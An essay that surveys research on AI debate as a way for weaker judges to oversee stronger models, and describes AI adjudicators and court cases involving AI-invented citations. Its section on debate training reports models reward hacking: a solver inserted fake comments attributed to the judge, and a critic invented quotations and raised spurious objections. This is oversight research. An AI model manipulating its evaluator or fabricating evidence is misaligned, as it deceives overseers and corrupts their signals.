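Suppose an organizer checks a model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts by repeatedly picking one of 20 requirements at random. If the schedule fails only one requirement, each pick has a 5 percent chance of landing on it. An organizer who carries out 95 percent of checks correctly would need 62 passed checks to reduce the chance of accepting a bad schedule to 5 percent. But the organizer could also wrongly fail a good schedule at any of those checks, so the chance of accepting it could be as low as 0.95⁶², or about 4 percent. Checking all 20 requirements would be less work.

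Stronger checks make the method practical. If each check exposes a false claim half the time and the person carries out 99 percent of checks correctly, five checks are enough. The person will then accept a true claim at least 95 percent of the time, provided the model answers every question adequately.

Asking for clarification does not count as a check, however convincing the answer sounds. The questioner can still follow up on suspicious answers, as a cross-examiner would, as long as a fixed share of the questions are random.

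### Assumptions that a court would doubt

Irving and colleagues acknowledge that a debater much stronger than its opponent may be able to tell lies the opponent cannot refute. Unequal advocates are a familiar problem in court, and the same problem arose in Suttle and Lillis's experiment with AI judges. The 2023 theorem does not require equal opponents, but the honest debater must be able to redo the whole calculation. Developers can match the debaters by using the same model for both, but the challenger may then overlook an error because it would have made the same one. Kim and colleagues' AI judges similarly accepted wrong answers that they would have given themselves.

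The theorems about written calculations also assume that the judge is right about the disputed step. A judge who is right about 99 percent of steps may still decide far fewer than 99 percent of debates correctly, because the debaters choose which step to dispute. If the judge would wrongly reject 1 percent of correct steps, an honest argument with 1,000 steps contains about ten that a dishonest challenger could dispute successfully. A dishonest prover could also place its error where the judge is likely to miss it. Irving and colleagues worry in particular about people who judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how to extend their results to a judge who is sometimes wrong.

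Finally, the dispute has to end in something the judge can check. Debaters can settle whether a total follows from a bill, or whether a photograph shows a parcel on a doorstep. But as Irving and colleagues point out, two debaters cannot usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody reveals the coin. In the Bessemer City case, the disputed step was whether the committee had asked the male applicants about their wives. If the only evidence is two conflicting memories, a debate can narrow the case to that question but cannot answer it.

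## Experiments with debate before human and AI judges

Most experiments on debate compare it with consultancy, in which the judge hears only one side. Researchers usually assign the sides, so one debater defends the right answer and the other a wrong one, while a consultant is assigned a wrong answer half the time.

### Early experiments and quotations the judge could trust

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to show that debate helps judges find the truth on a realistic task. People, many of them from New York University's debate team, argued about questions on science fiction stories. Only the debaters could read the story. They could quote short passages, and the software highlighted genuine quotations, so the judge could rely on their wording while doubting everything else. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to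 More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar experiment with AI debaters, judged by both people and language models. The table gives the percentage of questions that judges answered correctly.

| Study | Advocates | Judges | No advocate | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | not tested | 74 | 84 |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | not tested | 80 | 78 |
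| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 60 | 78 | 88 |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Language models | 48 | 54 | 76 |

Debate had no advantage when GPT-4 did the arguing in 2023. GPT-4 quoted much less of the story than people did and often repeated the same passages. Khan and colleagues used a later version of the model and picked the most persuasive of 16 drafts of each argument.

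Their results depended on the verified quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater defending the wrong answer could make up a story in which it was right, and the judge could not tell. But quotations alone did not protect judges from a dishonest consultant. In the 2023 experiment, human consultants quoted slightly more text per round than human debaters, yet judges made more mistakes with consultants. In 52 percent of those mistakes, the judge never got the key evidence out of the consultant, whereas in a debate the opponent could quote it.

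*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and science. AI judges did better with debate than with consultancy on all of them. When only the debaters could read the source article, judges also did better with debate than with direct answering, where they had no help, but not as well as when they could read the article themselves. When nothing was hidden from the judge, debate had little or no advantage over direct answering, and it reduced accuracy when the judge was the same model as the debaters. Much of the benefit in the early experiments therefore came from giving judges evidence they lacked.

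### More persuasive advocates

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the advocates were. Judges became more accurate as debaters grew more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. *Confirmation bias* (2025) attributes the drop in accuracy to judges agreeing more often with stronger consultants. The consultant is wrong half the time, so a judge who always agreed would be wrong half the time too.

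In the debates, models were more persuasive when they defended the right answer, and this advantage was larger for more skilled debaters. Kenton and colleagues also found that stronger debaters made judges more accurate, but the effect was smaller, especially on questions where the judge had the same information as the debaters.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) cite their earlier finding that AI debaters are more persuasive when they argue for what they believe. This should help judges when the model's belief is correct. But if both debaters are copies of a model with a mistaken belief, the copy defending that belief may have the advantage.

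The usual comparison also favors debate, because it assigns the adviser the wrong answer half the time, and real advisers are seldom wrong that often. Kenton and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that consultancy was probably an easy baseline to beat, and they also looked at cases in which the AI defended the answer it would have chosen itself. It chose correctly on 71 to 88 percent of questions, depending on the type. Judges did slightly better with consultancy when the AI chose correctly, but much better with debate when it chose wrongly, because the opponent could challenge the mistake. On the reading questions, where the AI was right most often, judges were more accurate overall with consultancy. Hearing a second side is therefore most useful when the first advocate is often wrong, or when accepting one of its mistakes would be especially harmful.

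### Judges who start with an opinion

The judges in the story experiments had no prior opinion about the answers. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 68 people who already had opinions about COVID-19, half of them mainstream and half skeptical of the mainstream views. They judged whether claims about the disease were true before and after hearing from GPT-4o, which cited sources. They could ask questions in both procedures.

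Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent, while consultancy left it about the same, at 61.4 percent before and 60.0 percent after. Consultancy still changed many judges' minds. Consultants won over 75 percent of the judges who had disagreed with them when the consultant was right, and 51 percent when the consultant was wrong. Judges' confidence was also less informative after consultancy, with an average Brier penalty of 0.335, compared with 0.231 after debate and 0.25 for always saying "50 percent".

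Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15 percentage points among people with mainstream views. Among the skeptics it was about 5 points and not statistically significant, partly because they improved somewhat after consultancy too.

Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people for five experiments on unfamiliar topics in science and technology. For each topic, about half the participants started with a correct general belief and half with a false one. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft have never existed, for example, is likely to believe that US policy on them in the 1970s concerned only exploratory research. Participants chose between a true and a false statement of this kind, said how confident they were, and then read a debate or took part in a consultancy. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

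Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after debate, a statistically significant gain, but stayed roughly flat after consultancy, going from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. These percentages correspond to 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, so the main comparison involves only about a third of the 507 participants. The debate group also started 10 points lower, which left it more room to improve. With so few people, its final accuracy has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it isn't clearly better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. The experiment is better evidence that debate can correct mistaken beliefs than that it makes people reliable judges.

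In another experiment, participants read a debate about one statement and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4 percent of the time, close to the result for people who answered about the statement itself. The debate may have changed their understanding of the topic, but their accuracy was not significantly better than chance.

### Voting and discussion among people

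Juries combine several people's judgments, and Carro and colleagues tested whether this helps. Small groups read a debate, answered individually, and then discussed the question. Accuracy rose from 52.0 to 63.0 percent after the debate, though this gain was not significant after correcting for the number of tests. The discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 62.2 percent afterward. When people instead discussed the question with two language models, their accuracy rose from 54.3 to 57.1 percent, which could easily be chance.

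Accuracy was higher when the researchers grouped individual answers from the experiments they had already run and took each group's majority vote. Groups were right 43.1 percent of the time before the debate and 62.5 percent after it. With votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent, the highest final figure for people in the study. Both gains were statistically significant. There were 72 groups, so the extra 2.8 points from weighting amount to two more correct groups.

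Confident judges were right more often in these experiments, which is necessary for weighting votes by confidence to make sense. After reading a debate, participants were right 61.3 percent of the time overall, but 74 percent of the time when they were at least 75 percent confident. In one of Khan and colleagues' debate experiments, judges who were that confident were right 94 percent of the time. Unlike an eyewitness at trial, these judges stated their confidence privately and immediately, before anyone could praise their choice.

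### When the judge is a language model

Carro and colleagues gave the same task to language models. The table shows how often five commercial models and one small open model chose the true statement when the researchers had not given them a starting belief.

| Judge | Before debate (%) | After debate (%) | Significant at the 5% level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 | No |
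| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 | No |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3 | 47.5 | Yes |

Consultancy also reduced Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 84.4 to 76.6 percent, a statistically significant drop. Unlike the human participants, most of the models started with the right answer, so a debate gave them little new information but did expose them to a persuasive case for the false statement. Carro and colleagues think this may explain why debate mostly didn't help AI judges in this experiment but did in Khan and colleagues' experiment, where the answer was in a story the judges had not been shown.

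The researchers also tried to make the models resemble the human participants by instructing half of them to hold a false belief. This lowered their starting accuracy to around 50 percent. Debate then raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53.8 to 60.9 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 50.3 to 60.1 percent, both significant gains. The accuracy of the other three commercial models hardly changed. The paper's title is therefore too sweeping in stating that weaker AI models do not correct their judgments through debate. These results are hard to interpret, because the prompt told the models to answer from the assigned perspective but to revise it if the debate gave them strong reasons. A model may have kept the false belief because the debate did not persuade it or because it was following the first instruction.

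In Rahman and colleagues' study, AI judges that role-played people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5 percent accuracy after debate, compared with 69.8 percent for AI judges without such roles.

### When a critic helps an AI judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for conditions that predict whether debate will help. One copy of a model solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle, and another copy, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged the solution. The judge could see the whole problem, so the critic had no hidden evidence to reveal. In the consultancy version, the solver defended its own solution without a critic.

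The researchers scored judges with a measure that gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions. They also read transcripts to see how often judges who reached a correct verdict had checked the solution themselves.

| Solver and critic | Judge | Change in score with debate (points) | Judge checked, consultancy (%) | Judge checked, debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100 | 100 |
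| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88 | 91 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +7.3 to +14.0 | 99 | 98 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82 | 31 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67 | 53 |

The Qwen3.5-122B pairing has two figures because the gain depended on the wording of the judge's prompt. In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge kept checking the solution. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarized what each side had said instead of working through the problem. Elasky and colleagues describe this as the judge treating the critic's objection as testimony rather than as a claim to verify.

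Both conditions held in the same three pairings and failed in the same two, so the experiment cannot show which matters more. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, an update that adds mathematics problems, reports that debate helped in five of eight pairings. The exceptions were again the weakest pairings.

Where debate helped, it mostly made judges better at telling right solutions from wrong ones, rather than more skeptical of all solutions. The share of wrong solutions they accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected about as many right ones as before. A critic could, for example, give an input that would make a program fail, and the judge could test it. Adding a second consultant did not close the gap between consultancy and debate on the programming problems, because the judge got more advocacy but no independent check.

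Almost all of the gain came from the critic's first message. Judges who read only that message reached the same verdict as judges who read the full debate in 94 to 99 percent of cases. An automated adjudicator may therefore get most of the benefit from a single independent critique, without running several rounds of debate.

### Panels of AI judges

Carro and colleagues also tested panels of three and seven AI judges. In the uniform panels, every judge was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers gave some copies a true belief about the topic and the others a false one, so that the false belief had a majority of one in half of the panels. If each judge had voted for its assigned belief, the panels would have been right half the time.

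The accuracy of votes in three-judge panels rose from 50.5 to 53.8 percent after debate, or from 52.5 to 55.3 percent with votes weighted by confidence. Neither gain was significant, and panels of seven did not do significantly better than panels of three. Discussion without a required consensus made little difference. Requiring the judges to agree reduced accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 percent.

The discussions went badly because judges tended to adopt the majority's view, right or wrong. In the three-judge panels, 25 percent of the judges in the minority changed their answer during discussion, compared with 8 percent of those in the majority. When the panel had to agree, 54 percent of minority judges switched to the majority's answer. Correct minorities switched more often than mistaken ones in the uniform panels, but less often in panels that mixed five different models.

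| Panel | Correct minority judges who gave way (%) | Mistaken minority judges who gave way (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8 | 17.7 |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5 | 8.6 |
| Three judges, mixed models | 18.7 | 25.8 |
| Seven judges, mixed models | 11.1 | 27.8 |

If 100 judges were in a correct minority and another 100 were in a mistaken one, the rates for seven copies of one model would lead about 17 to abandon a right answer and 9 a wrong one, a net loss of 8 right answers. At the rates for seven judges from mixed models, 11 would abandon a right answer and 28 a wrong one, a net gain of 17.

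Low confidence does not explain why the correct minorities in uniform panels gave way, since in the three-judge panels they were slightly more confident than the mistaken minorities. Carro and colleagues suggest that the incorrect views were more persuasive, or that the copies held the false beliefs more firmly even though their instructions were equivalent. The difference between correct and mistaken minorities may be partly chance, because it was not significant in the three-judge panels once the researchers controlled for confidence. The contrast between uniform and mixed panels was clear with seven judges but not significant with three.

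Judges built from different models may bring different knowledge to a discussion, while copies of one model share the same gaps and errors. But each judge in the mixed panels also played a person with a particular background, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the models from the effect of the roles. The overall benefit was also small. The mixed panels of seven were right 61.3 percent of the time before the debate, 58.3 percent after it, and 64.3 percent after discussion. The discussion improved accuracy significantly, but half of that improvement only made up for the drop during the debate.

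### Whether questioning adds accuracy

A trial combines opposition with questioning, and debate experiments can separate the two. Khan and colleagues had people judge some debates from finished transcripts and others in which they could question the debaters after each round. Accuracy was identical. Elasky and colleagues let an AI judge ask questions in preliminary tests and found no significant effect. Kenton and colleagues' 2024 results are similar. Cutting consultancy from three rounds to one left little room for follow-up questions but did not significantly change how often AI judges were right.

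By contrast, adding an opponent often improved accuracy even when the judge could ask questions in both procedures, as in Rahman and colleagues' study. The opponent knew what the other side was leaving out, while the judge had to guess what to ask about. Khan and colleagues found that judges' most common error in consultancy was failing to get key quotations from a consultant arguing for the wrong answer.

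Judges can expose a clumsy liar by asking questions. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, people who questioned GPT-4 chose the correct answer 87 percent of the time when it defended the wrong one, but only 74 percent of the time when it defended the right one. Some judges probably caught GPT-4 in a badly told lie or got it to argue well for the other answer. When GPT-4 defended the right answer, it had no equally decisive way to show that it was honest. Humans in the same role lied more skillfully, and their lies deceived judges 40 percent of the time.

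Cross-examination by a well-prepared opponent may still be useful, because in these experiments the judge asked the questions. The judge usually knew less than the advocates, while a good cross-examiner has studied the case. Elasky and colleagues' critic had a similar advantage over the judge in the pairings where debate helped, but it stated objections instead of asking questions. A fairer test would have the same informed critic question the solver in one condition and object directly in the other, then compare the judge's accuracy.

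### Training models by debate

Developers can also use a judge's verdicts to train the debaters. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that as models became better at winning debates about stories, their debates became slightly more useful to judges. Training a single advocate worked less well. The judge could not tell how strong the case for the other answer was or compare the two arguments. The advocate could also exploit the judge more easily because no opponent was there to object.

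This last problem is a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn a high score without doing the task well. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether an opponent prevents it. They trained a Gemini model to solve competition-style math problems, using a weaker Gemini model's approval as the reward. The weaker model judged each solution eight times. For example, if it accepted a solution six times, the solver received 0.75 points. In the debate version, a critic received the remaining 0.25. The same model played solver and critic, and the judge never saw the correct answers.

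Without a critic, the solver learned to manipulate the judge by inserting comments falsely attributed to the judge or the opponent. By 60 percent of the way through training, it did so in almost every solution. The judge's evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge's approval of the solutions kept rising while their accuracy fell.

With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed close to that level. The peak was 72.6 percent without a critic and 77.3 percent when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. The stability may matter more than the small gain of 2 points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy starts to fall and so can't stop training at the right moment.

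The critic did not become honest, however. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. But it earned points only when the judge rejected a solution, so it later rarely conceded and sometimes raised trivial objections to a problem's wording. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favored long answers. A limit of 50 to 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead models to exploit the judge unless developers add such restrictions.

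The judge was easier to fool when the researchers weakened it by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its reply to under 50 words. The critic then invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. A tool that verified quotations, like the one in Khan and colleagues' experiment, could have exposed some of these lies. Letting the solver reply to the critic raised the weaker judge's accuracy almost to what the stronger judge had achieved with a single critique. The extra round did not improve the stronger judge's accuracy.

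Kenton and colleagues describe another team's experiment in which debate training on easier mathematics problems made solutions more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. The solver could already answer most of the problems before training, which may have encouraged the exploitation, since a critic can win against a correct solution only by inventing a mistake.

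One possible fix is to reward the critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict. Kenton and colleagues tried this on problems with known answers. The critic could learn to recognize which solutions were right, but it learned only slowly to convince the judge, perhaps because the judge was erratic or would not change its verdict. The method also requires known answers, which developers would lack in the disputes where they most need a judge.

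## AI adjudicators in use

The American Arbitration Association, a private body that administers disputes outside the courts, introduced an AI arbitrator in November 2025. In arbitration, the parties agree to accept the decision of a person they have chosen. Milo (2026), in *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, writes that the AI arbitrator takes only low-value construction disputes that need no witnesses. It summarizes both sides' submissions, and the parties check the summary for accuracy. It then drafts a decision, which a trained human arbitrator reviews and finalizes.

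Some questions of credibility remain even when witnesses are excluded. Suppose a homeowner writes that the builder agreed to include new gutters in the price, and the builder writes that the homeowner turned them down to save money. If no email or contract mentions gutters, someone still has to choose between the two accounts or decide the point by the burden of proof. The wording of the submissions could also affect the outcome, because the better advocate often won when Suttle and Lillis used language models as judges.

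Cade's *UNC Law holds mock AI jury* describes a mock trial at the University of North Carolina in which Grok, ChatGPT and Claude served as jurors. A librarian transcribed the testimony and arguments live and passed the text to the models. The transcript left out the witnesses' demeanor, so the meaning of some answers may have been clear only to people in the room.

### A private tribunal for news stories

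The company Objection, launched in spring 2026, took on disputes in which credibility matters much more. Anyone who disputed a published statement could pay to have a panel of AI models rule on it. Smith puts the fees at $2,000 to $15,000 in *New Peter Thiel-backed venture lets anyone fight the press like a billionaire*. Objection's founder, Aron D'Souza, had led the lawsuit that bankrupted the news site Gawker. The billionaire Peter Thiel funded that lawsuit and also backed Objection.

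D'Souza argued that anyone can publish an allegation but almost nobody can afford to challenge one in court. The verdicts had no legal force, but he expected them to carry as much authority as a newspaper article. beSpacific's *Peter Thiel-Backed Tribunal Is Putting Journalists on Trial* describes an early case about a five-year-old Hollywood Reporter article on the film financier Michael Sackler. Another early case concerned Senator Bernie Sanders's claim that Benjamin Netanyahu is a war criminal, which depends on legal definitions as well as facts.

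According to Objection's *Objector FAQ*, the person objecting chose a statement, paid for the investigation and could invite the author to respond. Investigators then gathered evidence, and the panel gave its verdict after a countdown. The panel included models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google, according to Novara Media's *A New Startup Lets Rich People Use AI to Target Journalists* (2026).

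Objection's *How It Works* compared the company's procedure to cross-examination because each side could question the other's evidence. But the article's author could decline to take part, though the company warned that silence would have "reputational consequences". If the author stayed silent and the investigators found nothing in the article's favor, the panel would hear only one side. In experiments with AI advocates, judges generally made more mistakes when they heard only one side than when an opponent could reply.

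### How Objection treated anonymous sources

Objection's *Evidence & Standards* allowed the panel to consider official records, peer-reviewed research, datasets, credible investigative reporting and firsthand testimony recorded in a structured voice interview. It excluded unverifiable or unsourced evidence, speculation and persuasive argument. Participants could not be anonymous.

Salon (2026) criticized the system for rewarding documents and on-the-record statements while treating other evidence with suspicion. D'Souza had argued that information should not count if its source cannot be named. Salon replied that reporting on Watergate and on torture at Abu Ghraib relied on anonymous sources, and that an editor who publishes an anonymous source's claims knows who the source is.

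A panel that knows a source only as "an official" cannot examine the source's motives, eyesight or record of accuracy, so it has good reason to give the statement less weight than the editor did. But that is not a reason to ignore the statement. Suppose anonymous sources of a certain kind assert a true claim 70 percent of the time and a false one 30 percent of the time. One such source multiplies the odds that the claim is true by about 2.3, and three independent ones multiply them by about 12.7. If the claim started out as likely to be true as false, the three sources would raise its probability to about 93 percent, while a panel that excluded them would leave it at 50 percent.

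The panel couldn't tell whether the three sources were independent, or even whether there were three. An editor could confirm both, but then the panel would be trusting the editor. The rules also admitted "credible investigative reporting", so one newspaper's anonymous sources might have counted as evidence in a challenge to another newspaper's article.

An author could strengthen a case by naming a source, which worried press-freedom groups. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties organization, said that an Atlantic story about a national security issue would not exist without protection for anonymous sources. Asked about this in Straight Arrow News' *This startup wants AI to police the media*, D'Souza said that Objection could help restore trust in journalism but did not deny that it might deter whistleblowers.

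### Objection's other safeguards

Objection's *Glossary* places the burden of proof on the author. But Objection's *Understanding the Verdict Categories* allows a third verdict, "indeterminable", under which neither side wins or loses. This keeps an unproven statement from being recorded as false, but it also means the burden of proof has little effect unless the models applied it when deciding between "false" and "indeterminable".

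Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* recommends using panels of several AI models in arbitration to average out each model's leanings. But averaging does not remove leanings that the models share. The article also proposes recording the exact model and version that decided a case, which would let a losing party run the case again with one detail changed.

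Objection's *Honor Index* describes a score from 0 to 1,000 that rose when an author won a case and fell when the author lost. The company based this score on its own panel's verdicts, so if the panel wrongly disbelieved a reporter, the reporter's score would fall and look like evidence of unreliability. The *Glossary* lists "historical credibility signals" among the panel's inputs, so one wrong verdict could have contributed to another.

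Humans had a limited role in the decisions. According to Objection, they checked whether the procedure had been correct and resolved edge cases, and parties could appeal under certain conditions. A verdict based on the wrong source would not necessarily have reached a human reviewer if the procedure had been followed.

The company took the site down in late May. It cited feedback in a notice on the site, while D'Souza told Parmar (2026), in *The Peter Thiel Ally Who Helped Kill Gawker Wanted to Save Journalism*, that customers had asked for more complex investigations and were willing to pay more for them. The site had operated for only weeks, so there was little time to check its verdicts against later events.

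### An award that relied on invented decisions

Courts have also dealt with human decision-makers who seem to have let an AI decide for them. The fullest ruling is the Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). A Montreal care home claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars for a period when it had beds available but received no payment. In August 2025 an arbitrator dismissed the claim because the home's association gave notice of the dispute nearly three years after the health authority's refusal, and the contract allowed only 90 days.

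In his own reasoning, the arbitrator relied on one article, three court decisions and one arbitration award. Nobody could find the article, and the court decisions and the award did not exist. The reference numbers he gave for the court decisions belonged to unrelated cases. The health authority argued that the court needed expert evidence before it could conclude that he had used AI. The judge disagreed, applied the ordinary civil standard of proof and found that the arbitrator had delegated his authority.

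The court set the award aside in April 2026 without deciding that the result was wrong. Under Quebec law, a court cannot annul an award just because the arbitrator misread the law. The judge even rejected the argument that the contract's deadline was unlawful, since an appeal court had upheld a similar one. The problem was that the parties had not received a decision made by the person they had chosen from a list of ten.

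The court said the invented decisions were central to the arbitrator's reasoning, so a party could reasonably believe that checking them would have led him to reconsider, even if he had made up his own mind and used AI only to find supporting citations. It added that an award might survive if the use of AI was minimal or concerned a less important issue.

Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls the annulment the first of its kind to be publicly reported. The law firm also writes that every legal citation in the award was invented. This slightly overstates the finding, because the award contained other citations where the arbitrator summarized the parties' arguments.

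### South Africa and India

In *FJL v TGO* (2026), a father appealed to the High Court of South Africa against an order that kept his two children at their private school while he pursued another appeal. An acting judge had made the order in a judgment that contained wrong case numbers, quotations attributed to the wrong cases and a citation to a nonexistent decision, "Lubbe v Volkswagon SA". The lawyers on both sides agreed that the errors had not come from counsel.

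All three appeal judges upheld the order, and two of them declined to discuss AI. The third, Justice Opperman, wrote separately that AI was the most plausible explanation for the fictitious case. She did not find that the acting judge had used it, because he had not yet had a chance to answer. If she had been able to conclude that a machine had in fact made the decision, she would have held that the father had lost his constitutional right to have a court decide his case. Instead, she considered the matter afresh using real authorities and reached the same result. She also held that the acting judge should explain the errors before a professional body.

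Opperman quoted a stricter ruling that India's Supreme Court had issued four weeks earlier. The Indian judges held that a decision based on invented precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether or not the inventions affected the outcome. The Quebec judge, by contrast, weighed how serious the breach was and how much it had probably influenced the award. Under the Indian rule, a single invented case would undo an otherwise careful judgment. The rule is easy to apply and gives judges a strong reason to check their citations, but it can force the parties to repeat a case that the first judge decided correctly.

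Neither the Quebec award nor the South African order depended on an AI's view of a witness. The errors were found because anyone can look up a case number. If an AI had believed the wrong person and supported its conclusion with real quotations from the file, nobody could have found the mistake by checking a database. A summary of Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* raises the same problem of how to detect too much reliance on AI when there are no invented citations to reveal it.

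### Lie detection at borders and the EU's rules

From 2016 to 2019 the European Union funded iBorderCtrl, a research project in which travelers answered questions from an animated border guard on a screen. AI software analyzed their small facial movements and gave each traveler a deception score, which a human guard could consult. The developers reported accuracy of about 75 percent in an early test, but it had only around 30 volunteers, too few for a precise estimate. Reading faces is also unpromising because people who watch silent video distinguish lies from truth only about as well as they would by guessing.

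*We Tested Europe's New Lie Detector for Travelers* (Gallagher and Jona, 2019) describes a reporter's test at the border between Serbia and Hungary. She answered 16 questions honestly, but the system classified four of her answers as lies and recommended further checks. The Hungarian police did not carry them out, which prevented any harm, but they knew they were taking part in a trial. When Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament, sued for the project's documents, the EU's courts allowed the funding agency to withhold many of them to protect commercial interests, so outsiders could not fully examine the project.

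The EU's AI Act classes polygraphs and similar tools as high-risk, rather than banning them, when they are used at borders or in police work. It also classes as high-risk any AI that assesses the reliability of evidence in criminal investigations or in asylum and visa applications. AI that helps a court establish facts or apply the law is high-risk too, but AI that only does administrative work, such as assigning cases, is not. The Act treats arbitration like court proceedings if the outcome has legal effects for the parties. An AI arbitrator for construction disputes would therefore probably count as high-risk if offered in the EU, while a tribunal like Objection, whose verdicts are not binding, might not.

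Developers of high-risk systems will have to test the systems' accuracy, keep logs and design the systems so that people can oversee and overrule them. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment in force since July postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses described here, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

### What written reasons can reveal

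The Quebec judge gave several arguments for requiring written reasons. A judge who tries to justify a first impression in writing may discover that it is wrong. Written reasons also show the parties that someone considered their arguments, help them decide whether to challenge the result, and help a court review it.

The first benefit depends on who writes the reasons. An arbitrator who asks an AI to justify a conclusion will get a fluent justification whether the conclusion is right or wrong, and so loses the warning that comes from struggling to write one. A model may also benefit from reasoning before it answers, but if it reaches a verdict first, its reasons may only defend that verdict.

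Written reasons are still useful because readers can check them. In Quebec, the arbitrator's citations revealed the problem. In a credibility dispute, a model's written decision might reject the builder's account because his invoice was dated before the meeting he described. A reader can compare the two dates to check this.

A model's explanation may make a correct point that did not lead to its verdict. Objection promised users that they would "always know exactly why" the tribunal had reached its conclusion, and it published a transcript of the models' deliberation with every verdict. A transcript cannot support that promise. An applicant's tone influenced the loan-approval models that Arcuschin and colleagues tested, but the models usually did not mention it. If a builder lost because he wrote clumsily, the model might still cite the date on his invoice, and its whole explanation could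 be true.

An operator can test whether a model's stated reason mattered by changing the fact behind it. If the model gives a wrong invoice date as its reason for rejecting a builder's account, but still rejects the account after the operator corrects the date, the date was probably not decisive. These tests can reveal an influence that the operator thinks to look for, but they can't rule out others.

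### What a human reviewer can catch

Human review does not guarantee that a human made the decision. Milo describes writing the first draft of an arbitration award as a trainee. The losing party complained that the arbitrator had delegated the decision to him, but South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal rejected the complaint. The court asked whether the arbitrator had exercised his own judgment. He had given Milo his views before the drafting began and had then made substantial changes to the draft.

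A reviewer who first learns about a dispute from an AI's draft sees the AI's conclusion before forming their own. The draft may influence the reviewer even if it is wrong, much as an inadmissible settlement demand influenced the judges whom Wistrich and colleagues tested.

The problem is worse if the reviewer reads only a summary of the evidence. Suppose the builder wrote, "I think I mentioned the extra cost on the 10th, or it may have been after we'd started", and the AI summarizes this as, "The builder states that he gave notice of the extra cost on the 10th." If the contract required notice before work began, the summary omits the doubt that could decide the case. The reviewer will see only a clear statement and a conclusion that follows from it.

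The American Arbitration Association's procedure offers some protection because the parties check the AI's summary. The builder has no reason to correct a mistake that helps him, but the homeowner does, if she notices it. The check is therefore weaker when one party has little time, no lawyer or a poor command of the language. Checking the summary also can't reveal a mistake in how the AI weighed two statements it summarized accurately.

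Many people in arbitration seem willing to accept AI summaries. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Beyond the Courtroom* cites a 2025 survey in which 66 percent of respondents supported using AI to summarize submissions, and 77 percent were comfortable with AI-assisted calculations of damages, costs and interest. Summaries carry a different risk from calculations because deciding what to leave out involves judging which evidence matters, while a second person can repeat a calculation from the same figures.

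A better review would start with the original statements. The system could list the disputed facts with links to the relevant passages, and the reviewer could decide whom to believe on each fact before seeing the draft award. This would take more time, but low-value cases often depend on only one or two disputed facts.

If full review of every case costs too much, an operator could have people decide a random sample from the complete files without seeing the AI's verdicts. Suppose they decide 100 of 1,000 cases and disagree with the AI in ten. The disagreement rate across all 1,000 would then probably be between about 5 and 18 percent. Disagreements identify cases that deserve a closer look, including ones in which the AI's draft seemed sound, though they don't show whether the AI or the reviewers were right.

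The operator could also test the reviewers. It could take cases in which a hedge or contradiction in the original statement should change the outcome, and remove that detail from the summary. It could then give some reviewers only the summary and others the whole file, and count how many in each group notice the omission.
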